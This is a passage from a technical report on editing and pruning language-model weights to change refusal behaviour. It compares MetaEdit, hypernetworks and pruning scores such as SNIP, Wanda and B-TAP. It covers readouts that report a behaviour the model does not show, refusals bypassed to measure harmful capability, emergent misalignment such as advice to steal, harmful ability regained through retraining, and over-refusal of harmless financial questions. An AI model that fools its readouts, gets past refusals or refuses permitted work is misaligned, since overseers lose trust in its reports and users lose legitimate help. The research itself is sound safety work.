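The first term reaches zero once the answer has a probability of about 99%, and the second keeps the vector's length near 1. The author then multiplies the vector by 300 and adds it to the ordinary model's activations at layer 21.

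In the clearest example, the oracle answered that the model was thinking about birds. When the author asked the steered model for five animals, it listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren. The author then searched for a vector that would produce the same answer from the oracle with as little effect on the model as possible. The loss for this second search also penalized changes to the final layer's activations on neutral prompts. The new vector produced the oracle's answer equally well, but the model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, the model's text became incoherent and still named no birds. The result held in three attempts.

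The author designed the second search to find an ineffective vector, so it proves only that such vectors exist. The plain searches are a better guide to what happens when nobody is looking for a failure, and they were unreliable too:

- The author estimates that most examples showed the intended effect about 40% of the time, without having counted systematically.
- A vector for a male user produced menswear suggestions only when the author subtracted it, the reverse of what the loss should favour. Another vector for the same answer also made the model reply in Dutch.
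- A vector for "owl" had almost no effect, and one for refusing the current question worked only occasionally.

The author also compared the vectors with ordinary steering vectors made from contrasting texts. Nearly all the pairs were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.05, yet both kinds of vector made the oracle give the chosen answer. A readout can therefore respond to many unrelated directions, so a high score doesn't show that a direction is the one the model uses to produce the behaviour. This evidence comes from one small model and hand-picked examples, but the same problem could easily affect the Reader, whose billions of weights could contain many such directions.

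### One step against many

MetaEdit computes only one gradient, which gives it fewer opportunities to exploit errors in the readout. Suppose two changes to the weights affect the Reader's score for a description. The first alters behaviour and adds 1 to the score per unit, up to a total of 1. The second alters only the report and adds 0.1 per unit without limit. A first gradient step moves ten times as far along the first change as along the second. An optimiser that had to raise the score by 3 would gain 1 from the first change and then have to move 20 units along the second to gain the remaining 2.

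Long optimisation has this effect because it recomputes the gradient after each step. When the changes that affect behaviour stop improving the score, the gradient points toward whatever still improves it, including weights or activations unlike any in the training data. A single step uses only the gradient at the starting point, so it can't search for errors far from there.

Taking only one step does not guarantee that it goes in the right direction, though. If the Reader were ten times as sensitive to the change that alters only the report, the first step would already go mostly toward that change. Single-step changes to images often fool image classifiers. This argument also requires the step to be small.

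Chen and colleagues evaluate the edited model by its answers to prompts rather than with the Reader, so exploiting the readout can't by itself make MetaEdit look successful.

### Other routes from text to weights

A hypernetwork produces a LoRA directly from a text, without a readout. Its training loss measures how well the adapted model performs the task. The Reader learns the opposite mapping, from an update to a text, and MetaEdit is meant to reverse that mapping with a gradient. A simpler option is to fine-tune the original model on the description itself.

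| Route | Preparation for each base model | Work for each new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MetaEdit | 17,184 updates, with about 1.1 million training steps in total (own arithmetic), then 2,800 steps for the Reader | One sentence and a few backward passes |
| Steering in *LatentQA* | Training a decoder on 16,732 items | Question-and-answer pairs, ordinary instructions and many gradient steps |
| Hypernetwork in *Parametric Skills* | 101,119 skill documents and many worked examples of their use | One document and one forward pass |
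| Fine-tuning on the description | None | One sentence and repeated training steps |

In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train their hypernetwork in stages. It first learns to produce a LoRA that lets the model write out a skill document from memory, then one that lets the model imitate worked examples of the skill. On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, Qwen3-8B completed 56.6% of tasks without a skill, 75.9% with the document in its prompt and 93.4% with the generated LoRA.

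Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning reached 91.2%, just six fewer of the 274 tasks (own arithmetic), so the worked examples may account for most of the gain. The benefit was also much smaller on SkillEval, which tests more realistic software work. Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.8 there with generated LoRAs and 58.6 with no skill.

The worked examples are essential. Zhao and colleagues also tested a hypernetwork that had only general pretraining, like the earlier system SHINE. Its LoRAs cut Qwen3-8B's success on ALFWorld from 56.6% to 18.6%. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-9B, leaving out the second stage, which teaches the use of skills on simpler tasks, lowered the SkillEval score from 63.1 to 50.1, below the 60.2 the model scored with no skill.

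*LatentSkill* (2026) reports similar gains from about 171,000 skill documents and 737 worked examples. Its LoRAs raised Qwen3-8B's success on the unseen part of ALFWorld to 69.4%, compared with 56.0% when the same skills were in the prompt. The worked examples cover only eight skills, all for the two benchmarks in the evaluation, so the result is weak evidence about how the method handles descriptions of unfamiliar behaviour. *vSFT* also depends on examples. Its hypernetwork learns from successful attempts made with advice in the prompt, and must produce a LoRA that leads to the same actions without the advice.

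The direct evidence that text can be turned into useful weights is therefore stronger for hypernetworks than for MetaEdit, but it mostly covers detailed instructions for kinds of task that appear in the hypernetworks' training. MetaEdit's preparation also uses demonstrations, but the claim for MetaEdit is broader because its training items have no special connection with the behaviours it is meant to edit.

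Fine-tuning directly on the description needs neither a Reader nor a hypernetwork. It lowers the same loss as MetaEdit but starts from the original model's weights, so its first step follows the gradient at θ₀ instead of at θ_R. Chen and colleagues use that gradient as a control when choosing rows to prune. Any advantage of MetaEdit must come from how the Reader's training changed the gradient's direction.

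A weakness of this route is that the loss trains the model only to write a sentence about refusing, not to refuse. Related evidence suggests that such training can be narrow. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 invented biographies and interviews for each of 100 people. The models then answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same facts appeared in yes-or-no questions. Learning to describe a behaviour may similarly fail to produce it, although those experiments tested facts, and habits may transfer differently. Chen and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would fine-tune the original model on each target description, limit the change to the same rows and the same size as MetaEdit's, and compare the refusal rates.

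## Pruning guided by examples of the behaviour

Chen and colleagues take their gradient from a sentence describing the behaviour they want. In the older approach, researchers collect prompts and answers that show the behaviour, called a calibration set, and use them to find which of the original model's weights those answers depend on. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to safety in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They used two scores from earlier work on shrinking networks, SNIP and Wanda, and added one of their own, ActSVD. They found that only about 3% of the weights in the Llama 2 chat models matter for safe behaviour but not for ordinary tasks.

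### Scoring single weights

For SNIP, the loss L of an example is −ln p(answer | prompt), and the score of the weight in row i and column j is

SNIP score = average over examples of |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

This is the first-order estimate from the first section without its sign. A high score means that removing the weight would change the probability of the answers a lot, up or down. In the row (2, −1) with gradient (0.3, 0.1), the two weights score 0.6 and 0.1. Removing the 2 would make the answer more probable and removing the −1 would make it less so, but the scores don't show this difference. SNIP also leaves out curvature and the joint effects of removing several weights.

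Wanda needs no gradient. Its score is

Wanda score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

where X_j lists the values that input j takes at each token of the example answers, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is exactly the size of the change in the layer's output when that one weight goes to zero. With the single input (3, 1), the row (2, −1) scores 6 and 1.

Wanda leaves out everything after the layer, so a weight can score highly because it strongly affects an output that later layers barely use. When the answer has only one token, the gradient for W_ij is the input h_j multiplied by e_i, the rate at which the loss changes with the row's output, so the SNIP score is the Wanda score multiplied by |e_i| (own derivation). Both methods therefore rank the weights within a row in the same order, but Wanda doesn't account for which rows' outputs matter for the answer. Wei and colleagues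 avoid this problem by ranking each weight only against others in its row. Wanda should be a weaker guide than SNIP for MetaEdit, which must choose between whole rows.

When an answer has many tokens, their contributions to the gradient can cancel, whereas Wanda adds up squares, which cannot. Wanda also treats each input separately. If two inputs are always equal and their weights are equal and opposite, removing both weights changes nothing, yet Wanda may give each a high score.

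### Scoring directions in a layer's output

ActSVD looks for patterns across a whole matrix. The researchers record the inputs that reach the matrix W during the example answers and place them in a table X, with one column per token, so that WX contains the layer's outputs. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which these outputs are largest. If the columns of U are the r strongest directions, the matrix

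Ŵ = UUᵀW

keeps only the part of the output that lies along them. Of all matrices with rank r or less, Ŵ comes closest to reproducing the original outputs on the examples.

Suppose a layer's two outputs on three tokens are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). One direction, halfway between the two output axes, accounts for the whole pattern, but removing either row of the weight matrix would lose half of it. ActSVD can find such a shared direction, whereas a score for single weights cannot. However, removing a direction generally changes every weight in the matrix, so the result doesn't identify particular weights or rows.

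Like Wanda, ActSVD does not take the loss or the later layers into account. It finds directions with large outputs, and many of these directions probably carry grammar or general vocabulary that any answer would need.

### Protecting ordinary tasks

All three scores have this last problem to some extent, because an answer about a dangerous subject also depends on weights that produce correct sentences. Removing the highest-scoring weights could simply break the model. Wei and colleagues therefore score the weights a second time on ordinary instructions and answers, and exclude those that matter for both. The set difference is

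S(p, q) = S_target(q) − S_ordinary(p)

where S_target(q) contains the top q% of weights for the target behaviour, S_ordinary(p) contains the top p% for ordinary tasks, and the minus sign means leaving out any weight that appears in both. With q = 1 and p = 5, a weight in the top 1% for the target stays in the model if it is also in the top 5% for ordinary tasks. For ActSVD, the equivalent is to consider only the part of the target's directions at right angles to those of ordinary tasks.

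The set difference uses only the ranks of the scores, so a weight just inside the top p% is protected and one just outside is not, even if their scores are almost equal. It also protects only abilities that the ordinary examples exercise. If these examples contain no mathematics, weights that matter mainly for mathematics may rank too low to be protected. MetaEdit's pruning rule compares a target with controls for a similar reason, though its target and controls are sentences.

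### Keeping the sign

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, use pruning to investigate how models produce harmful answers. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), changes the SNIP score by keeping its sign:

I(W_ij) = average over examples of W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij

The examples are harmful requests with harmful answers. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about −I, so removing a weight with a negative score would make the harmful answers less probable. B-TAP prunes only these weights. If the row (2, −1) belonged to such a model and had the gradient (0.3, 0.1), its scores would be 0.6 and −0.1. B-TAP could prune only the −1, even though SNIP ranks it lower.

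Keeping the sign also changes the average. A weight that scores 0.6 on one example and −0.6 on another has a signed average of 0, but its SNIP score is 0.6 because SNIP averages absolute values. The signed score favours weights that have an effect in the same direction across many harmful answers. For ordinary tasks, Orgad and colleagues use the absolute value to protect every weight with a strong influence.

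The experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. One calibration set has 412 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, paired with answers that each model generated while its refusals were bypassed. The other has 412 instructions with answers from Alpaca, a general collection from which earlier researchers had removed safety-related items. For ordinary examples, 412 worked better than 128, and larger samples brought no meaningful gain.

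Orgad and colleagues score both sets as plain text, without the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's. They found this much more effective, perhaps because scoring with the markers picks out weights that process a conversation's format.

They choose p and q using 100 further AdvBench requests and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Among the settings that bring harmfulness below a threshold, they pick the one with the best TriviaQA accuracy. The final sets contain about 5 to 10 of every million weights in each model (0.0005% to 0.001%). In a model with 14 billion weights, the upper figure is 140,000 weights (own arithmetic).

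For Llama, q is 0.004%, so if the final set is at most 0.001%, subtracting the ordinary set from the target set must have removed roughly three out of four candidates (own arithmetic). Most of the weights that contribute strongly to harmful answers in this model are therefore also among the top 0.07% for ordinary tasks.

### How far harmful answers fell

Orgad and colleagues test the pruned models on 150 requests from HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful prompts, in five categories that include malware and hate speech. They bypass the models' refusals in several ways to measure what the models can still produce. StrongREJECT, a classifier, scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and relevant its help is.

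In one of these tests, pruning lowered the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.17 to 0.00 for Qwen2.5-14B. Across five other kinds of bypass, the reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%. However, pruning did not help at one intermediate strength of one attack, where the pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the unpruned model 0.218.

A low harmfulness score can mean a refusal or a broken answer. When the pruned models can still refuse, they tend to do so even under pressure to comply. When the researchers also disable the ability to refuse, the models often write repetitive or meaningless text. For Qwen2.5-14B, the coherence of answers to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the coherence of answers to trivia questions barely changed. The damage is therefore selective, but part of the fall in harmfulness comes from answers that Chen and colleagues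 would count as garbled.

In the tests with refusals disabled, which are also the hardest, the pruned models scored 0.35 for Llama, 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.46 for Qwen2.5-32B. Llama had scored 0.67 before pruning, so it kept about half of its measured ability to give harmful answers. The unpruned Qwen models scored about 0.65 on the AdvBench validation requests. If they scored about the same on HEx-PHI, pruning removed around 80% of the smaller model's score and around 30% of the larger model's (own arithmetic).

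On the AdvBench requests themselves, the reductions under the same conditions were 82% to 95%, with a loss of at most five points of TriviaQA accuracy. The pruning settings may differ between the two tests, but the gap suggests that some of the effect is limited to requests like those used for scoring.

### Whether the choice of weights matters

Any pruning might weaken a model's answers, so Orgad and colleagues repeated the tests after pruning randomly chosen weights. Each random set matched the original set in the number of weights per matrix and the distribution of their absolute values. Across three random sets, pruning changed neither harmfulness nor performance on ordinary tasks.

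This rules out the number of weights as the explanation, but it is a weak control. Most single weights in a large model have almost no effect, so a random choice of 10 in a million will rarely include an important one. A stricter control keeps the highest-ranked weights and removes the next group of the same size. According to their scores, these weights also support harmful answers, but less strongly.

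Removing the next-ranked group of weights also reduced harmfulness, but consistently less than removing the top group. The gap was wider in the harder tests and in the two Qwen models. In Llama, removing the next group damaged instruction following more than removing the top group did. In the Qwen models, it damaged ordinary tasks less but also had a much smaller effect on harmful answers. The ranking therefore helps identify which weights matter, though weights below the chosen cut-off also influence harmful answers.

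Another control tested whether B-TAP can isolate any ability it targets. The researchers scored weights on the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, then pruned the weights that support factual recall. In all three models, factual accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The method could not remove factual knowledge without wider damage, which makes the cleaner result for harmful answers more informative. One comparison can't establish how unusual the ability to give harmful answers is in this respect, and the researchers don't claim it is the only separable ability.

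Orgad and colleagues also searched for a short stretch of layers that could account for the effect. They pruned only the selected weights within a given range of layers and compared the result with pruning all the selected weights. For the Qwen models, no continuous range covering half the layers came close to the full effect. For Llama, one range of 16 out of 32 layers was sufficient, but none of the 8-layer ranges tested within it was. Editing only a few neighbouring layers would probably miss much of this mechanism.

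### Costs on ordinary tasks

The evaluation covers mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), code (HumanEval and MBPP), knowledge (including MMLU and GPQA), instruction following (IFEval and Alpaca) and reasoning (short multiple-choice questions). Orgad and colleagues report that performance remains largely intact, with instruction following suffering most. On inspection, they found that the pruned models were more cautious and tended to refuse too much.

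| Measure, before → after pruning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
| Average on multiple-choice benchmarks | 0.63 → 0.58 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |
| Refusals of harmless financial questions | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0.0% → 1.4% |
| Apologies before answering those questions | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 73.0% |

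The loss in performance may be larger than two of these figures indicate. Orgad and colleagues used TriviaQA to choose the pruning settings, so the four-point loss there partly reflects that choice. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, guessing alone earns a high score. If the average covers the six reasoning tests in the study, half with two options and half with four, a guesser would score about 0.375. Llama's fall of 0.05 is then about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, and the fall for Qwen2.5-14B is about a seventh (own arithmetic).

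Pruning had a side effect on harmless financial questions that general benchmarks largely miss. The researchers wrote requests for financial advice, a subject close to things that models learn to refuse, such as help with insider trading. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of them, and the share that received a long answer fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models, pruned with the same method, still answered most questions. Qwen2.5-32B gave long answers to 89.7%, down from 98.8%, but apologised in 45.9% of cases, which it had never done before pruning.

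Pruning had a similar effect on questions about harm. Orgad and colleagues asked the models to explain why a request was harmful, which a moderator might reasonably want to know. Refusals rose from 50% to 100% for Llama and from 1% to 99% for Qwen2.5-14B. When they bypassed these refusals, average scores for the explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 and from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 5. The explanations were still fairly good, so the knowledge remains in the model, though an ordinary user would seldom see it.

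Pruning also made both models more likely to label harmless requests as harmful. The rate rose from 2% to 32% for Llama and from 0% to 8% for Qwen2.5-14B. Both models still recognised at least 90% of harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues conclude that writing harmful answers and understanding harm depend on largely separate weights. The sets of weights they identified for the two abilities barely overlap, but the effects of pruning on behaviour are less separate.

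### Transfer across kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether harmful answers depend on separate weights for each subject. They scored weights on one category of harm, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They removed requests that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning based on any single category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others, with few exceptions, which suggests that harmful answers on different subjects depend on some of the same weights.

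The sets of weights chosen for different harmful categories also overlapped considerably, but the overlap between a harmful category and TriviaQA was close to zero. Examples of one kind of harm can therefore identify weights with a much wider role. This is relevant to whether a general description such as "refuse dangerous requests" could do the same.

The transfer may occur because the shared weights handle something common to all harmful content, or because they support compliance with any request the model has learned to treat as suspect. The rise in refusals of harmless financial questions fits the second explanation better, because answering them involves no harmful content.

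Orgad and colleagues called the mechanism unified in the title of an earlier version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. They now claim, more cautiously, that the pruned weights are necessary for much of the behaviour but not sufficient. Keeping only those weights and setting the rest to zero makes the model collapse.

### Misalignment that spreads after fine-tuning

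Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on bad answers in one narrow subject makes a model behave badly in others. For example, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice suggested to an unhappy wife that she steal from her husband. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning the model before fine-tuning it could prevent this spread.

The experiments used three datasets: bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, and risky financial advice. For each dataset, the researchers scored weights using 1,000 prompts paired with answers from a model that had already learned the bad behaviour. They then pruned a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned it on the other 5,000 examples, and asked it eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it was badly misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the training subject.

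Pruning reduced emergent misalignment, usually even when the researchers pruned with one dataset and fine-tuned on another. Pruning random weights did not. The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour as well as unpruned ones, even on the examples used to choose the weights, so pruning had not stopped the fine-tuning from working. After pruning, the model trained on medical advice suggested couples therapy to the unhappy spouse.

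Removing the weights for harmful answers worked much less well, reducing emergent misalignment only in some cases and by a smaller amount. Different kinds of harmful request can therefore share weights without every kind of bad behaviour sharing them. Pruning for emergent misalignment also had side effects, including a clear drop in coding performance for Qwen2.5-14B when the researchers used the extreme sports data.

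The result depends on having a model that already shows the problem, because the scores are computed from its answers. A developer could use the method to prevent a known kind of harmful fine-tuning from spreading. It is less clear how the method would help with a kind that nobody has yet observed.

### Aligned and pretrained models

Orgad and colleagues also compare models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each model, they try many pruning settings and look for the largest fall in harmfulness among those that lower TriviaQA accuracy by at most five points. A large fall within this limit means that the weights behind harmful answers are easy to separate from those behind factual recall.

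| Largest fall in harmfulness | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.3% | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 37.1% | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Llama and OLMo show the expected difference, but the Qwen models barely do. The researchers note that the pretrained Qwen models already refuse 40% to 48% of the test requests, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of refusal. Mistral's instruction-tuned version had no explicit safety training. Most of the improvement from pruning it disappears when it can't refuse, so pruning mainly increased refusals and had little effect on its ability to write harmful answers.

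OLMo's developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, so pruning can be tested after each one. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, pruning reduced harmfulness by 82.4%, but by only 38.5% with refusals disabled. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, the reductions were 98.0% and, with refusals disabled, 83.1%. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training first adds a tendency to refuse, and later makes harmful answers depend on fewer weights that are easier to separate from the rest.

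The checkpoints can't show which part of the training caused the change, because each stage also adds new data and more training steps. The researchers acknowledge this and call for a controlled experiment. Models with larger drops in harmfulness also tended to have larger increases in refusal, with a correlation of 0.656. Refusal therefore explains some of the apparent separability, but the tests with refusals disabled show that it doesn't explain all of it.

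Model size also matters. In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the researchers could not separate harmful answers from ordinary performance at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion they could, but with a considerable loss of performance, and the separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. Qwen3-14B is in the favourable size range, but the study did not test that newer family.

### Recovery after further training

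Pruning does not delete what a model knows about harmful subjects. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on a small number of harmful examples, the models regained much of their ability to give harmful answers. The remaining weights can evidently compensate, at least partly, for the missing ones. This kind of pruning is therefore a weak barrier against someone willing to retrain a model whose weights anyone can download.

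The recovery was incomplete, and StrongREJECT scores seem to overstate it. The retrained models often copied the form of a harmful answer but left out the useful details. The researchers asked another language model to rate how much each answer would help a malicious user, from 1 to 10. Unpruned models with the same fine-tuning had a median rating of 9. The pruned models received more ratings between 1 and 4, although some of their answers still scored highly.

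One request in this test was for a tool to generate fake business reviews. The unpruned model listed the features of such a tool, including invented reviewer profiles and support for several websites. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description of the tool. StrongREJECT scored the unpruned model's answer 0.95 and the pruned model's answer 0.81.

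## Pruning guided by a description, and its effect on refusals

Orgad and colleagues needed hundreds of harmful requests and answers to find the weights they pruned. Chen and colleagues instead use the Reader's gradient for a sentence to choose output rows. They then compare how many harmful prompts the original model refuses with and without those rows.

They repeat this for two target descriptions. In the safety description, the update taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and still answer harmless ones. In the other, the update made the model more willing to comply. This second description matters here only as a check of direction, because opposite descriptions should move the refusal rate in opposite directions if the method responds to their meaning.

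### From two million rows to a few thousand

The candidates for pruning are all the output rows in seven kinds of matrix. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-14B 40 layers, each with 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads, the parallel units of attention. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a study of how language models store earlier text, lists 128 numbers per head and 5,120 in the list passed between layers. The row counts follow from these figures (own arithmetic).

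| Matrix | Output rows per layer |
|---|---|
| Query | 40 × 128 = 5,120 |
| Key | 8 × 128 = 1,024 |
| Value | 8 × 128 = 1,024 |
| Attention output | 5,120 |
| Gate (multilayer perceptron) | 17,408 |
| Up (multilayer perceptron) | 17,408 |
| Down (multilayer perceptron) | 5,120 |
| Total | 52,224 |

Forty layers of 52,224 rows each make 2,088,960 rows. The gate and up matrices have equal numbers of rows, so subtracting the other five entries from the per-layer total and halving the remainder gives 17,408 for each.

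Removing a row has a larger effect in some matrices than in others. The multilayer perceptron applies a function that maps zero to zero to each gate output, then multiplies the result by the matching up output. Zeroing a hidden neuron's gate row or up row therefore switches that neuron off for every input. Removing a key or value row affects five query heads, because 40 query heads share 8 key-value heads. Rows in the down matrix have 17,408 weights, and rows in the other matrices have 5,120. The largest edit, 10,445 rows, therefore removes between 53 and 182 million weights, depending on how many of the rows are in the down matrix (calculated for this report). That is several hundred times as many as Orgad and colleagues removed from a model of similar size.

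The first stage of selection ranks rows by the length of their gradients, which measures how sensitive the loss on a sentence is to changes in the row. Chen and colleagues compare the gradient for the target description with gradients for control sentences about over-refusal, an empty update and random noise. They don't write out the formula for this ranking, but they describe their formula for mathematics edits as a modified version of it. Undoing the modifications gives

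score = P(target) × [1 − the largest of P(over-refusal), P(no change), P(random)]

P is the row's percentile among all candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1. A row at 0.99 for the target and 0.95 for one of the controls scores about 0.05, while a row at 0.70 for the target and no higher than 0.20 for any control scores 0.56.

This formula may favour rows with only moderate gradients. Some rows affect almost any text, so their gradients are probably large for every sentence. A row with the same percentile P for the target and the highest control would score P(1 − P), which peaks at the middle of the ranking (own derivation). The controls reduce the risk of removing rows that the model needs for all its writing, but they may also exclude some of the rows that affect the target most. No figures show how large the chosen rows' gradients are.

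The 50,000 highest-scoring rows, or 2.4% of the total, go on to the second stage. For each one, Chen and colleagues compute

D = ⟨original weights of the row, gradient for the row⟩

and select the rows with the most negative values. They test four budgets: 209, 1,044, 2,089 and 10,445 rows, or 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5% of all candidates. The largest budget takes about a fifth of the 50,000.

### What removing those rows should do

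Zeroing a row changes the loss on the description by −D, to first order. When D is negative, the loss rises and the description becomes less probable.

The row (2, −1) with gradient (0.3, 0.1), used earlier, has D = 0.5, so the rule would not select it. With gradient (−0.3, −0.1), the same row has D = −0.5 and is a good candidate for pruning. Zeroing it should raise the loss by 0.5, making the description about 61% as probable as before.

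A signed edit with the same gradient would instead move the row slightly further from zero. A step of −0.35 times the gradient, for example, changes the row to (2.105, −0.965). A signed edit toward the same description would enlarge any row with negative D, and these are exactly the rows that pruning removes (own derivation). Orgad and colleagues compute the same product for single weights and also prune those for which it is negative, but they aim to make the scored answers less probable.

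Chen and colleagues found that pruning for the safety description increased refusals, and pruning for the opposite description reduced them. This is the reverse of what we would expect if a higher probability for the safety description goes with more refusals. They describe both shifts as intended, and don't explain why they chose the most negative values.

### How the test counts refusals

The 1,253 harmful prompts come from four collections: 520 from AdvBench, 320 from HarmBench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 100 from JailbreakBench. The models answer without a system prompt, in at most 1,024 tokens. They use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the original and pruned models can be compared on a single answer to each prompt without the randomness of sampling.

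These settings don't suit Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen's *Quickstart* warns against greedy decoding in this mode because it can cause endless repetition and worsen performance. Its examples allow up to 32,768 new tokens. Chen and colleagues don't state whether thinking was on. But it is on by default, and their classifier first removes any reasoning block at the start of an answer.

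If thinking was on, the 1,024-token limit may have cut off some answers before the model had finished reasoning. The classifier would then have had no final answer to judge, or would have searched the unfinished reasoning for refusal phrases. An edit that shortened the model's reasoning could therefore raise the measured refusal rate just by letting more refusals appear within the limit. About 78 additional refusals of this kind would account for the whole increase under the safety description (own arithmetic). Reporting how many answers reached the limit would help to rule this out.

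The classifier removes the reasoning, then checks each answer for fixed refusal phrases and signs of garbling, and labels it as a refusal, a non-refusal or garbled. The paper does not list the phrases. *SLDR* (2026), which concerns defences against malicious fine-tuning, describes a classifier of this kind. That classifier converts the answer to lower case and counts it as a refusal if it contains any of six phrases, including "sorry", "cannot" and "it's important to". It would mislabel a compliant answer that recommends safety goggles because "it's important to" protect the eyes.

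Missed refusals can be a bigger problem. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93.0% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly ones that were worded indirectly. String matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it agreed with human labels on 90.0% of answers to XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that look similar. WildGuard, a language model trained to classify such answers, agreed on 96.3%.

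String matching has the advantage of giving the same result every time, and a trained classifier can make systematic errors of its own. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, usually flagged fewer over-refusals than string matching did for fine-tuned Gemma models. On a base model without instruction training, string matching flagged fewer, probably because such models don't reliably use standard refusal phrases. The accuracy of a phrase list therefore depends on how a model words its refusals, which an edit can change.

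Errors matter more if pruning changes their rate, because a constant error rate would alter the size of the measured change but seldom its direction. Suppose the list catches 56.4% of the original model's refusals, as in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. If pruning made the model use stock phrases more often, so that the list caught 62.4%, the measured rate would rise from 57.9% to 64.1% with no additional refusals (own arithmetic). This assumes that false alarms stay the same share of flagged answers. Reading a sample of answers from both models would show whether anything like this happened.

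### The measured changes

The original model refused 57.9% of the harmful prompts. Zeroing 0.5% of rows raised the rate to 64.1% when the safety description guided the pruning, and lowered it to 55.4% when the opposite description did. Chen and colleagues plot results for all four pruning budgets but give exact rates only for the largest.

Treating the answers before and after pruning as independent samples of 1,253 gives a first idea of the uncertainty (own arithmetic).

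| Comparison | Difference in refusal rate | Approximate 95% interval | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety description against original | +6.2 points | +2.4 to +10.0 | 3.2 |
| Opposite description against original | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.4 | 1.3 |
| Safety against opposite description | +8.7 points | +4.9 to +12.5 | 4.5 |

The increase is unlikely to come only from the choice of prompts. It would remain significant after a strict correction for testing two descriptions at four budgets, which requires a change of about 2.7 standard errors. The decrease is too small to distinguish from no change.

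Every model answers the same prompts, so the samples are not independent. A paired test depends on how many prompts switched between refusal and non-refusal. The net changes are about 78 more refusals under the safety description and 31 fewer under the opposite one. Dividing each net change by the square root of the number of prompts that switched gives the difference measured in standard errors (own arithmetic).

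| Prompts whose label changed | Net gain of 78 refusals | Net loss of 31 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 600 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

If the two sets of answers were unrelated, about 600 prompts would change, which is why the last row matches the independent calculation. Fewer probably changed, so both results may be clearer than the first table suggests. The paper does not include the counts of changed prompts, which would settle this. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), which edits a model that controls a robot, does release its paired outcomes. In one comparison, the robot's successes at picking up eyeglasses rose from 10 of 64 trials to 48, with 40 trials changing from failure to success and 2 from success to failure.

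The evidence is weaker if many of the 1,253 prompts are variants of the same request, because an edit may change the answers to them together. If this doubled the variance of the difference, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors instead of 3.2.

The choice of rows is a further source of variation, which a larger set of prompts could not reduce. Each description leads to one set of 10,445 rows, and any two sets might affect refusal differently, whatever the descriptions mean. Suppose that sets chosen at random from the same pools changed the refusal rate with a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure). The difference between two such sets would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and a gap of 8.7 points would be only about 1.5 times that (own arithmetic). Measuring the real standard deviation requires several random draws from the 50,000 rows kept for each description.

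### Other ways of choosing the rows

Chen and colleagues compare MetaEdit with four other methods at the same row budgets. SetDiff contrasts each row's activations on 260 harmful and 260 harmless examples. Wanda and ActSVD use one of these groups for each direction, and the fourth method picks rows at random. MetaEdit uses neither group.

With most of these methods, refusal rates either moved the same way for both directions or stayed close to the original. Wanda and ActSVD also produced a lot of garbled text, while MetaEdit produced almost none in any condition. A change of a few points in MetaEdit's refusal rate is therefore unlikely to come from broken answers, at least the kind the checks can detect.

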